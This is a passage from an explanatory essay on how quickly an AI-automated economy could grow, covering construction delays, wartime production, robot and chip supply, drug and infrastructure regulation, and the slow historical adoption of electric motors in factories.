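| 0.03 | 0.030 | 0.028 |
| 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.38 |
| 1.60 | 0.98 | 0.54 |

A two-year delay barely affects the slow economy but more than halves the growth of one that would otherwise double in ten months. Delays also weaken every other improvement. In the last column, doubling the productivity of capital from 0.8 to 1.6 raises growth by less than half if construction still takes two years. A very fast economy would therefore gain more from faster construction than from more productive capital.

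Binder's full calculation uses separate delays for buildings and equipment. With no delay for equipment, a two-year delay for buildings cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49. He expects the real delay to be much shorter. Most factories take one to two years to build, but Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and he thinks robot crews working day and night could finish a typical factory in three to six months. He also counts only about half of the construction time as delay, because builders install some of the materials near the end.

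Tesla's factory shows that rapid construction is physically possible, but the project had strong government support and used a familiar kind of building on flat land. Chip plants and nuclear reactors are much harder to build. Binder's shortest delays also exclude the time builders spend waiting for permits.

Some production methods would suit a fast-growing economy better than those used today. Automated factories need no offices or canteens, and building a machine to last thirty years is wasteful if the economy doubles thirty times before the machine wears out. In 1947, American industry used more labour and less capital per dollar of output, so cheap robot labour could make some old methods worth reviving. Allowing for such changes, Binder estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. This estimate is much less certain than his first result. For example, his upper limits on how much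 engineers could cut the cost of each type of equipment are guesses by the AI model Claude, not based on measurements.

### Starting from today's economy

These growth rates apply to an economy that already has the ideal mix of industries, and no real economy is close to it. Machinery makes up about 1% of American output but would be 17% in the fastest-growing economy. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* therefore starts with the present mix and calculates the quickest route to the ideal one. The calculation assumes that each industry can produce only as much as its existing plant allows, and that people keep consuming as much as they do now.

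Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because both industries are small compared with what the economy could divert to them. Electricity is the slowest of the important industries to double, because it is already large and power stations need a lot of capital for each dollar of output. With plants running day and night and no construction delays, electricity takes 2.4 years to double. Realistic delays raise this to about four years, but the next doubling takes only about two more years. If people save only 30% of output and construction delays average a year, the first doubling takes almost seven years.

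In a simpler version of the model, the timing of growth depends only weakly on the initial investment. If investors put 13% of national output into a robot economy that reinvests everything it makes, total output doubles in about five years. If they put in only 0.1%, it takes about twelve. The second investment is 130 times smaller, so the robot economy needs about seven more doublings to reach the same size, and each doubling takes roughly a year.

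The four years begin when AI and robots can do all the work, and the model assumes that a planner with perfect foresight directs investment. Real investors would build some of the wrong factories and hesitate to build others. But firms would probably have built many robots and power stations before automation was complete, which would give the economy a head start.

Most discoveries would not have to wait for the whole economy to double. A catalyst that fits existing chemical plants needs very little new capacity. A new battery needs factories and machine tools, which are among the first things an automated economy could supply. For products like these, manufacturing might take one or two years, instead of the five in the illustrative 40-year timeline. But a process that makes all the world's steel with electricity would have to wait for power stations that every other growing industry also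 needed.

### A wartime test

The United States made a similar shift in the Second World War. Car makers produced more than 3 million cars in 1941, then stopped civilian production in February 1942 and turned to tanks, engines and aircraft. Ford began building its Willow Run bomber factory near Detroit in the spring of 1941 and completed the first bomber there about a year and a half later, in September 1942. The factory had made only a few dozen by the end of that year, but in 1944 it was making more than 400 a month.

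Much of the delay came after Ford had put up the building. Engineers had to design and make thousands of dies and fixtures for shaping and holding the parts, the Army kept changing the design, and the company struggled to find and keep workers. AI and capable robots would have helped a great deal with the tooling and the labour shortage, but less with the Army's design changes.

The national figures show how much the pace differed between industries:

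| Output | Period | Increase | Average doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military aircraft | 1940 to 1944 | From about 6,000 a year to 96,000 | 1 year |
| Machine tools | 1939 to 1942 | From about $200 million a year to $1.3 billion | 1.1 years |
| All industrial production | 1940 to 1943 | About 90% | 3.2 years |
| Electricity from utilities | 1940 to 1944 | About 60% | 6 years |

As in Binder's model, machines grew fastest and electricity slowest. Firms achieved this growth with human workers, whom they had to recruit and train. This is good evidence that a determined country can increase its machine tool output several times over within three years.

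The wartime expansion is weaker evidence about the economy as a whole. The United States entered the period with about 8 million people unemployed and many idle plants, so some of the growth came from putting existing capacity to use. Electricity supply may have grown slowly partly because the war effort did not need twice as much. The machine-tool boom ended in 1943, when the war plants had most of the equipment they needed, whereas in Binder's model growth continues for many doublings.

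### Forethought's three stages

Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes a similar process that begins before robots can replace manual workers. In its forecast, AI masters thinking before physical work, so growth comes in three stages.

At first, AI would direct human labour. It could watch a worker through a phone camera and give advice at each step, or reorganise whole factories. Forethought estimates that workers would become about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, while the number of manual workers would double as people left office jobs. Multiplied together, these changes would raise physical output roughly tenfold, within a few years according to the summary of *The Industrial Explosion* on a discussion forum.

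This estimate seems much too high. The factor of three for firms comes from the gap between average firms and the best ones, but AI advice would not close all of it. Using American data on manufacturing plants, Binder finds that a plant near the top of its industry produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant. He attributes only about a third of the variation between plants to things AI could replace, such as management and education. For a typical manufacturer, that means a gain of little more than 10%. Doubling the number of manual workers would double output only if they had enough machines.

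In the second stage, robot factories would build more robot factories. One of Forethought's two estimates of how fast this could happen uses figures for American manufacturers, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of capital. (The original has "billion" instead of "trillion", evidently by mistake.) If all of that value were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Running plants day and night under better management could reduce this to a year or less.

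The other method is to calculate how long a robot takes to earn back its cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year would take five months. Forethought raises this to one or two years because the robots would also have to build new factories, then lowers it to about a year because AI would replace the engineers and managers. But it later says that the first doublings would probably take "a few years, rather than months or decades". The last doubling of the world's robots took six years, but solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have all at some point doubled about every two years, so a few years seems more defensible.

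Forethought and Binder both estimate roughly a year, but their estimates are not independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with the idea of comparing output with capital. Both estimates also rely on the fact that a dollar of industrial capital produces roughly fifty cents to a dollar of value a year.

The third stage is nanotechnology, in which tiny machines assemble products from very small parts. Small animals can reproduce quickly. In good conditions, fruit fly populations double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so Forethought suggests that the shortest possible doubling time for machines is days or weeks.

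To see whether machines could reach that limit, it uses learning curves, which relate falling costs to growing production. In most industries, costs halve with every one to five doublings of output. Extending these curves until robots use 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth gives a doubling time of a few days on cautious assumptions and less than a second on aggressive ones. This range is so wide that the method is almost useless for estimating the actual speed. Fruit flies and rats show that fast replication is physically possible, but they don't have to build complex machinery such as turbines. Forecasts of when new products will reach the market should not depend on this stage.

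### Whether there would be enough capable robots

Firms installed about 540,000 industrial robots worldwide in 2024, and roughly 4.7 million were in use. Most of them repeat fixed movements in car and electronics factories. Manufacturers shipped roughly 10,000 to 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025, many of them for research and demonstrations.

In Binder's fastest scenario, there are more than 20 million robots after about four years. Even if humanoid production doubled every year from its 2025 level, it would reach only a few hundred thousand a year in that time, so other manufacturers, especially car makers, would have to convert their factories. Binder cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that firms could make 5 to 15 million humanoids a year by 2030 if demand rose very sharply. Current vehicle production makes this estimate more plausible, because the world makes roughly 90 million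 cars and other vehicles a year, and each contains far more material than a robot. The precision gears and screws in a robot's joints would probably be harder to supply than the metal.

Producing robots matters only if they can do the work. Binder argues that an AI that could do every remote job could also control a robot, since those jobs already include animation, engineering and real-time control. He adds that human-controlled machines have handled radioactive material since the 1940s and now perform surgery, so robots are limited by their intelligence rather than their hardware.

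Remote control is good evidence that machines can do skilled physical work, though operators usually work more slowly through a manipulator than with their own hands. A $30,000 robot working at a quarter of human speed would still pay for itself in about six months, compared with six weeks at human speed. Reliability is a bigger concern, because even the A-Lab's robots need people to clear blockages, and a building site is much less predictable than a laboratory.

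Binder expects displaced workers to move to any tasks that robots could not do, as in Clancy's model. With one task in twenty left to people, production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short again. This holds if those workers have the skills and are willing to move, but a redundant accountant, for instance, could not immediately start repairing robots in remote mines.

### Chips, memory and grid equipment

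Data centres make up only 0.5% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, so even expensive chips would barely slow it. But a product that is a small part of total cost can still limit growth if nothing can replace it and it is hard to make in larger quantities. Spending more money then helps only after someone has built new plants.

Advanced chip production is the obvious place where delays could persist even if AI automated engineering and adoption. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print these chips, and it sold fewer than fifty in 2024. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC began building its first plant in Arizona in 2021 and started large-scale production there in late 2024. If new plants kept taking more than three years to reach large-scale production, chip output could not double every year for long.

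Whether chip production would hold back robots depends on how much computing they need. On Binder's central estimate, 20 million robots working around the clock would need about 5 million of today's AI chips, roughly as many as Nvidia, the largest supplier, sells in a year. Existing production could cover that if other users gave up some of their chips. If each robot needed a hundred times as much computing, they would need 500 million chips, and chip production would limit the whole expansion. More efficient AI could reduce the need, and simpler chips could handle some of a robot's movements. But AI doing office work and research would compete for the same supply.

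A sudden rise in demand can exceed production capacity, as has already happened with computer memory. In October 2025, SK Hynix, one of the three main manufacturers, said that it had already sold its entire output for 2026. Memory makers had lost money in earlier gluts, so they had reason to be cautious about building more plants. AI could design a new plant faster, but someone would still have to invest billions of dollars without knowing whether demand would last.

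Grid equipment has similar queues. In mid-2025, American buyers waited about two and a half years on average for a large power transformer. In the third part of his series, Binder counts only the three months it takes to make one, because the rest is a queue. This makes sense for his long-run growth rate, since transformer factories would eventually grow along with everything else, but less so for the first few years, when a new power station would still face the queue.

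His model of the transition includes shortages, because no industry can produce more than its plants allow. But it has only 71 industries and puts transformers in the same one as refrigerators and washing machines, so spare capacity for making refrigerators can relieve a shortage of transformers. Real refrigerator factories would need different equipment and special steel to make transformers. The model has the same problem with advanced chips, which it combines with every other kind of computer and electronic product. Four years for the first doubling of electricity is therefore more likely to be too short than too long, unless manufacturers expand transformer and advanced chip production before full automation arrives.

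### Possible growth and likely growth

Even a perfect version of this model would show only what an economy could do. Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, considers Binder's work good evidence that such an expansion is possible, but very little evidence of how likely it is. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* makes the related point that new bottlenecks may appear soon after AI replaces human labour, and that institutions also affect growth. Binder grants that economists who expect slow growth may be right that full automation will not happen, but he insists that this is a claim about technology, not economics.

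He also argues that rapid growth would be hard to prevent. If two countries start level, and one reinvests all its output while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the other's industrial capacity after two years. Governments that feared falling behind would therefore have a strong reason to keep investing. This is persuasive for weapons and the industries that support them, but less so for everything else. The fastest-growing economy mostly makes machinery, metals and buildings, and private investors will pay for those only if they expect someone to buy what the new factories eventually produce.

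## Regulation and proof of safety

The illustrative 40-year timeline included four years for regulation, which stayed the same while every other stage sped up. Whether those four years could also shrink depends on how that time is used. Officials spend only part of it making decisions. Developers spend much of the rest running tests and writing applications, and lawsuits delay some projects for years.

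### Evidence, applications, reviews and lawsuits

A developer first gathers evidence that a product is safe and works, then prepares an application. Officials review it and decide whether to approve the product. The developer may then appeal a refusal, or opponents may sue to overturn an approval.

Gathering evidence on a new drug takes longer than reviewing it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) describes three phases of human trials. Phase 1 tests safety in up to about 100 people over several months. Phase 2 looks for signs that the drug works in up to several hundred patients and lasts from several months to two years. Phase 3 usually involves 300 to 3,000 patients and takes one to four years. The FDA then aims to review the application within 12 months of receiving it, or within 8 months for priority drugs.

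Nuclear reactors spend longer in review. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build and run two new reactors in March 2008, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved the application in February 2012. Construction problems kept the reactors from entering service until 2023 and 2024, so the review caused much less of the delay than construction did. Applications also take a lot of labour. NuScale, which designs small reactors, reported spending more than $500 million and two million working hours on the material for one design approval. New fuels need tests that nobody can speed up. The first samples in one American programme spent about three years inside a test reactor.

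Few steps in approving a power line take a fixed amount of time, but many people must consent. The developers of SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, applied to cross federal land in 2008. The federal government approved a route in 2015, but the military and state regulators raised objections, and the developers did not get federal approval for a revised route until May 2023. Tribes and conservation groups then sued.

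| Part | New drug | Reactor or power line | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | Roughly 2 to 7 years of trials, plus gaps between them | About 3 years to test a new reactor fuel; up to a year or more for wildlife surveys | Fixed time, and finding patients |
| Preparing the application | Months | Months to several years | Skilled work |
| Official review | 8 to 12 months | Almost 4 years for Vogtle; 4.5 years on average for federal environmental impact statements from 2010 to 2018 | Skilled work and consent |
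| Appeals or litigation | Uncommon | Months to years | Consent |

Regulators can review projects faster when a government insists. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months. That December, its staff finished the safety evaluation of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the 27 they had originally planned.

### What the COVID-19 vaccines compressed

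The COVID-19 vaccines are the best test of how fast this stage can go when money and political will are plentiful. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Eleven months later, the FDA authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine for emergency use.

Designing the vaccines took almost no time. Moderna, which made a similar one, settled on its design within two days of the sequence's publication and injected its first volunteer in March. Earlier research made this possible. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown how to alter messenger RNA, the molecule that carries the vaccine's instructions, so that the body reacted less strongly against it. Other researchers had developed fatty particles to carry RNA into cells, and work on the related MERS virus had shown how to hold the key viral protein in a useful shape. The lag between the 2005 discovery and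 the vaccines was fifteen years.

In 2020, vaccine developers saved time mainly by overlapping steps that they normally take in sequence. Pfizer and BioNTech put all three trial phases into a single study and enlarged it as early results arrived. Both they and Moderna began large-scale testing on 27 July. Companies also made doses before they knew whether the vaccines worked. The American government paid several of them to do this and promised to buy 100 million doses from Pfizer if the FDA authorised its vaccine. Some of these vaccines failed, including both of Merck's, which it abandoned in January 2021.

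The FDA took three weeks to review Pfizer's emergency application, applying a lower standard than it does for full approval. It granted full approval the following August, after examining more data.

Some waits remained. Volunteers received Pfizer's two doses three weeks apart, and the FDA wanted about two months of safety data after the second dose for at least half of them. Researchers also had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease. If a vaccine works well, nearly all the cases occur in the placebo group, which receives a dummy injection, so:

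waiting time ≈ cases needed ÷ (size of placebo group × share falling ill each month)

If 20,000 people receive a placebo and 0.4% of them fall ill each month, a trial takes two months to record 160 cases in that group. At 0.04% a month, it would take twenty months, unless the company recruited ten times as many volunteers. Pfizer's trial had about 43,000 participants and ran while infections were surging. By the final analysis, 170 had fallen ill, 162 of them in the placebo group. More volunteers could have further shortened the wait for cases, but not the two months of safety observation.

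An AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved only a few days in 2020. AI could have helped more with production and delivery. The American government had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of the year, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by 30 December.

The vaccines are therefore good evidence that regulators and companies can cut years from the usual process without skipping large trials, but weaker evidence that they can do so for ordinary drugs. Few diseases infect people quickly enough for a trial to give results within months, and few products receive that much attention. If AI produced hundreds of promising drugs at once, a shortage of trial patients and reviewers could delay them.

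### AI in the regulator's office

By late 2026, both regulators and companies were using AI for paperwork. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, for work such as summarising side-effect reports and comparing drug labels. One official said it cut review tasks from three days to minutes. Some of his colleagues told CNN that it also cited nonexistent studies, so they had to check its answers.

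Microsoft and Idaho National Laboratory began working together in 2025 on software that drafts the engineering and safety reports in nuclear licence applications. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has developed PermitAI, a set of tools to help officials search past environmental reviews and sort public comments.

Tools like these could save a company such as NuScale a large part of its two million hours. They matter less for drugs. Even if AI eliminated the FDA's entire review, a drug would arrive only about a year sooner, because the trials would still have to be done first.

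### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine used AI to develop rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. One AI system picked the protein to block, and another designed molecules to block it. Ren, Aliper and colleagues (2024), in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, report that going from finding the target to choosing a molecule for development took about 18 months. *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* gives three to five years as the norm. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* advises caution about the 18-month figure because it comes from the industry.

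| Step | Date or duration |
|---|---|
| From target to chosen molecule | About 18 months |
| From project start to first test in people | About 30 months |
| Phase IIa trial (71 patients, 12 weeks of treatment) | June 2023 to August 2024 |
| Phase III trial (320 patients, 52 weeks of treatment) | First patient in September 2026 |
| Approval, if all goes well | 2029 or 2030 |

The approval date is based on an estimate by Zuojun Xu, who leads the phase III trial. In the announcement by Insilico Medicine (2026), he expects approval three to four years after phase III starts, "under favorable conditions". Human testing began in late 2021, so getting from the first human tests to approval would take eight or nine years, more than five times as long as choosing the molecule took. If choosing a molecule usually takes three to five years, AI saved between one and a half and three and a half years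 in a process of more than ten.

Yet the disease itself accounts for little of the time in trials. Patients take the drug for 12 weeks in phase IIa and 52 weeks in phase III, 64 weeks in total. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* reports that 22 hospitals needed nine months to enrol the 71 patients in phase IIa. At the same rate per hospital, the 47 centres in phase III would need about 19 months to enrol 320 patients, which is longer than the 52-week treatment. Another 25 months passed between the last patient finishing phase IIa and the first starting phase III, though some of that time must have gone on analysing results and planning the next trial.

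If Insilico could recruit every patient at once and start each trial as soon as the last one ended, the whole process would take two years: three months for phase I, three for phase IIa, twelve for phase III, and six for analysis and review. That would be at least four times as fast, without any change in the biology. AI could plan the trials and search medical records for suitable patients, but immediate recruitment is unrealistic because the disease is uncommon and patients still have to agree to take part.

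Insilico could not safely skip phase III on the evidence so far. After 12 weeks, the 18 patients on the highest dose could exhale an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while the 17 on placebo could exhale 20 millilitres less. Because the groups were so small, the plausible ranges for these averages overlap (11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and −116 to 76 for placebo). AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that the results on quality of life were largely inconclusive.

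### Replacing trials with prediction

Amodei argues that a more effective drug needs a smaller trial. Other things being equal, the number of patients needed falls with the square of the effect, so a drug with twice the effect needs a quarter of the patients. If rentosertib's effect were twice as large, its trial would need 80 patients instead of 320, and recruitment would take about five months instead of 19.

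Safety is harder to establish with few patients. However well a drug works, researchers need to test it on about 3,000 patients to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that affects one in 1,000.

AI might reduce the need for patients further by predicting what a drug will do. A trial is a way of finding something out, and if a model could find it out as reliably from data on cells, genes and earlier patients, the trial would only add delay. Regulators already accept limited versions of this idea. In April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out many animal tests for antibody drugs, partly in favour of computer models. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a statistical method in which AI predicts how each trial patient would fare on a placebo. Researchers use the predictions to remove some of the random variation between patients:

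patients needed with predictions = patients needed without × (1 − ρ²)

If the correlation ρ between predicted and actual outcomes is 0.5, a trial of 320 patients could shrink to 240. If ρ is 0.9, it could shrink to about 61. But the method still relies on real patients taking the drug.

To approve drugs without testing them on patients, regulators would have to trust a model's predictions about drugs that nobody has taken, and they can learn whether to trust it only by comparing its predictions with what happens to people. To be 95% sure that fewer than 1% of the drugs a model classifies as safe are dangerous, they would need to see about 300 such drugs turn out safe, without one failure. The FDA approves about 50 new drugs a year, so this would take about six years at the present rate, or 18 months if AI quadrupled that rate.

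Past trials could supply some of the evidence sooner. In a version of this approach, Ren and colleagues trained their models on data published before a certain date, then checked whether the models picked targets that drug companies later became interested in. This is a sensible check against hindsight, but it measures companies' interest, and many promising targets fail in patients. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), the company also has AI software for predicting trial outcomes. It used the software on rentosertib but is still running a year-long trial of the drug against placebo.

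Doctors have been wrong about plausible predictors before. In the 1980s they gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because they assumed that fewer irregular beats meant fewer deaths. A trial of two of these drugs then found that the death rate among patients taking them was more than double the rate on placebo.

Trials therefore seem likely to get smaller long before they disappear. Regulators could also approve a drug based on a strong prediction and require the company to follow the first patients closely. The FDA has had a similar arrangement, called accelerated approval, since 1992. Patients would get good drugs sooner, but some would take drugs that turned out to be useless or harmful.

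### Dourado's case that law holds back the largest sectors

Drug regulators have a procedure that ends in a decision, but in other sectors the law may block a technology indefinitely. In *Heretical thoughts on AI*, the economist Eli Dourado argues that productivity grew so slowly in the age of computers and smartphones because the obstacles in the largest sectors were mainly legal and political.

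He says local land-use rules drive up the cost of housing, and anyone who wants to build a power plant, mine or transmission line faces years of permits, opposition and lawsuits. In transport, the government had resisted smaller crews on freight trains and had banned supersonic flight over land for fifty years. In health, he cites a rise in the cost of clinical trials from $10,000 to $500,000 per patient, and attributes most of it to dysfunction in the industry. The internet removed none of these obstacles, and he sees no reason to expect more from AI. Media has few such barriers, but it makes up only about 2% of the world economy.

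Dourado wrote this in 2023 about AI as a tool that people use, so he does not address AI that does all the work. But most of his argument also applies to full-chain automation, because an AI that can build houses cheaply still needs permission to build them. The AI could write better planning applications, but it could also write objections for the neighbours. A British service called Objector already sells AI-written objections.

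His examples differ in how long they would delay a discovery. In *Eli Dourado AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, he expected cures for cancer and ageing to get through the FDA within several years, even though he considers the agency broken. But a zoning rule has no time limit, and people may wait decades until a majority wants to change it.

New technology can weaken the case for a rule, though. The supersonic ban existed because of sonic booms. In early 2025, the company Boom flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. A few months later, President Trump ordered the aviation regulator to repeal the ban and write noise limits instead. The change still came through ordinary politics, as Dourado says it must, but a better aircraft made it easier to argue for repeal.

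### Whether competition would loosen the rules

Competition between countries and states is the main reason to expect looser rules. If one country allows AI-designed drugs or factories years before its neighbours do, those neighbours will see the benefits they are missing. Companies can also choose where to start. Insilico ran its early trials of rentosertib in Australia, New Zealand and China, and all 47 phase III centres are in China.

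But a company cannot always use one country's approval in another. In 2022 the FDA declined to approve sintilimab, a cancer drug whose main trial had taken place only in China, and asked for a trial that reflected American patients. Houses and power lines cannot move. Competition puts the most pressure on rules about things that can, such as software, laboratories and factories.

Crises have led to both stricter and looser rules. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. During the AIDS epidemic, patients pressed the FDA for faster access to drugs, which led to accelerated approval. Very rapid change would probably bring more disasters and more products that people desperately want, so rules could tighten in one field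 while they loosened in another.

### The Texas pause

Texas had been competing to attract data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on, but it tightened its rules in 2026. By August, companies had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 gigawatts of new supply, more than five times the grid's record demand. About 90% of the requests came from data centres. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data centre seeking a connection, and none could go ahead until the audit was complete, according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026).

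Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers* (2026) reports that developers had to disclose information including their finances, owners, power and water use, and plans to protect neighbours from noise and traffic. ERCOT also postponed its first study of how much power it could give each project. Jacobs's *Texas hits pause on 1,800 data center projects* notes that Abbott's order exempted sites with their own power supply and those outside ERCOT's area. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026) reported that about 300 large data centres might face delays.

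In September Abbott also halted environmental permits for data centres. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that campaigners noticed the state was still approving some. The environmental agency then shut down its automated filing system and made developers apply on paper. Automated permitting saves time only while the authorities want to approve permits quickly.

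The agency resumed issuing permits in mid-November. As of 28 November, National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* had found no public sign that ERCOT had ended its own pause. By then Abbott had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa. She had promised an immediate moratorium until legislators passed stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

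The pause was partly a reasonable response to poor information. Only 28 of 377 data-centre firms had answered an earlier state survey about their water and power use, and many connection requests were speculative. In September ERCOT excluded 373 projects, with 302 gigawatts of demand, from its first study. If the audit removes projects that nobody will build, serious ones might connect sooner. Four months is also short compared with the historical lags, although a moratorium under Hinojosa could last much longer.

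Other places tightened their rules at about the same time. New York had imposed a moratorium on large data centres in July. Loudoun County, Virginia, had voted to pause new applications, according to news that appeared alongside DCD's *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*. KSL's *Texas governor orders pause on new data center approvals pending audit* cites a June poll in which only a third of Americans approved of the pace of construction.

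Competition may have failed to prevent this because a place loses little by refusing a data centre. People in Texas can still use AI that runs in another state, and they avoid the noise and the strain on their water and power. But patients who live where a cure is illegal lose a great deal. Competition should therefore loosen the rules on medicines sooner than the rules on data centres, mines and power lines, which a fast-growing automated economy would need in large numbers.

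## Complementary investment: rebuilding work around a technology

Once a technology is legal and factories can supply it, its users often gain little until they have reorganised their work around it. In the illustrative 40-year timeline, this stage took eight years. American factories took about 45 years to switch from steam to electricity, although electric motors worked well long before the switch was complete.

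### How electricity changed the factory

In the 1880s most factories ran on a single large engine. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how the engine turned steel shafts that hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and turning them used a third to three-quarters of the engine's power. If a shaft broke, every machine in the room stopped.

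Manufacturers began using electric motors in 1883, but at first they changed only the source of power. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the usual shafts and belts. The mill got cheap power from a dam upriver, and the weavers worked as before.

During the 1890s some firms switched to "group drive", dividing the long shafts into short ones, each with its own motor and group of machines. Managers could then shut down one department while the others kept working. Group drive typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but energy was only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so the saving came to less than 1% of total cost.

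The big gains came from "unit drive", in which every machine had its own motor. Owners could arrange machines in the order that materials passed through them. Removing the overhead shafts made room for cranes and better lighting, and a breakdown stopped only one machine. In 1901 the engineer Francis Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers, who often found that electric driving raised output by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Firms with disappointing results were probably less keen to report them, so the typical gain may have been smaller.

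The table shows how slowly electricity spread. The first figure is from David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000), and the rest are from Devine.

| Year | Electric share of the power capacity driving machinery in US factories | How factories typically used motors |
|---|---|---|
| 1889 | Under 0.5% | To turn the old shafts |
| 1899 | Under 5% | To turn the old shafts, with some group drive |
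| 1909 | 25% | Group drive |
| 1919 | 53% | Group drive, with unit drive spreading |
| 1929 | 78% | Unit drive |

Productivity rose later still. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) reports that the output American manufacturers got from a given amount of labour and capital grew by only 0.2% a year from 1909 to 1919, then by 5.3% a year from 1919 to 1929. According to the figures Devine uses, output rose 64% in the second decade, while working hours fell 5% and capital grew 8%. Electric motors already supplied half the power when the surge began, which suggests that the new layout mattered more than the new power source.

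Electricity was only part of the cause, though. David and Wright point out that mass immigration from Europe had ended and real industrial wages were 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Firms therefore had a strong reason to use workers more efficiently. Ford's assembly-line methods were also spreading, and firms may have been catching up on investment that the First World War had delayed.

### Why the switch took so long

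Engineering caused part of the delay. Toolmakers had built their machines for belts and had to redesign them for motors. By 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models. Engineers also disagreed about the best arrangement, and one at General Electric still recommended group drive for many uses in 1926. AI could have shortened this work considerably.

Electricity was also expensive or unavailable in many places until utilities built large power stations. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity, but by 1919 utilities supplied the power for 57% of it. This part of the delay came from the lack of cheap, widely available power, and fixing that mostly required construction.

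David and Wright attribute the slow adoption before the 1920s largely to a third cause: replacing a working steam-powered plant was unprofitable. Japan's experience fits this explanation. By 1930 its factories had electrified further than American ones, even though they depended entirely on borrowed technology. Many small Japanese weaving firms went straight from hand looms to electric ones, so they had no steam engines to abandon. They also benefited from what American engineers had already learned, so the comparison can't show how much each advantage mattered.

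### When it pays to scrap working equipment

Suppose an industry's machines last 25 years, their ages are evenly spread, and owners replace them only when they wear out. Then owners replace 4% of the machines each year, and after ten years 60% are still the old type, however good the new type is. Whole plants turn over even more slowly. IndustryWeek's *Aging assets rebuilding US manufacturing* cites a 2006 survey in which fewer than 10% of American plants were less than five years old, so new plants were appearing at under 2% a year. Owners do replace machines inside old buildings, but an old building can limit the layout, as it did when factories adopted electricity.

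An owner can also scrap a machine early. What the old machine cost no longer matters, because that money is gone. Ignoring resale value, scrapping pays if:

old running cost − new running cost > P × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ)

Here P is the price of the new machine, including production lost during the changeover, r is the interest rate and n is the number of years the machine will be useful. The right-hand side is the yearly payment that would pay off the new machine over its life. For an old machine that costs $500,000 a year to run, and an interest rate of 8%, the results are:

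| New machine | Yearly payment | Cut in running costs needed to justify scrapping |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million, useful for 25 years | $94,000 | 19% |
| $500,000, useful for 25 years | $47,000 | 9% |
| $1 million, useful for 5 years | $250,000 | 50% |
| $500,000, useful for 5 years | $125,000 | 25% |

An owner whose machine has worn out must buy a new one anyway, so if the two types cost the same, even a 1% saving is enough to justify switching. That is why, as Devine found, few manufacturers wrote off working equipment, while new plants could adopt unit drive from the start. Still, gains of 20 to 30% should have justified quite a few early conversions. Either many owners did not believe the figures, or the changeover cost much more than the motors.

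Automating every step from discovery to adoption would affect this calculation in two opposite ways. If robots halved the price of the machine, a 9% saving would be enough, rather than 19%. But if AI kept inventing better machines, an owner might expect this year's model to be obsolete in five years and wait. A steady stream of discoveries could therefore slow the adoption of each one.

Fast growth would make old equipment matter much less. If an industry doubled its capacity every two years, as it might in a fast version of Binder's automated economy, it would have four times as many machines after four years. The old type would make up only about a fifth of them, even if none had been scrapped early.

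### AT&T and its telephone operators

The equipment calculation treats each machine as separate, but changing one often means changing many other things too. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) studies why AT&T, the largest American company for most of the twentieth century, took decades to automate the single task of connecting telephone calls. Operators did this by plugging cables into a switchboard, and they once made up more than half of AT&T's workforce. Inventors developed a mechanical switch in the 1880s, but AT&T began installing such switches only in the late 1910s and retired its last manual exchange in 1978.

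Feigenbaum and Gross found that nearly every other activity in the business depended on how operators worked. Customers, for example, were used to asking a person for a connection. To dial for themselves, they needed new telephones and a consistent system of numbers. AT&T could begin automating calls only after it had adapted the technology and the company to each other.

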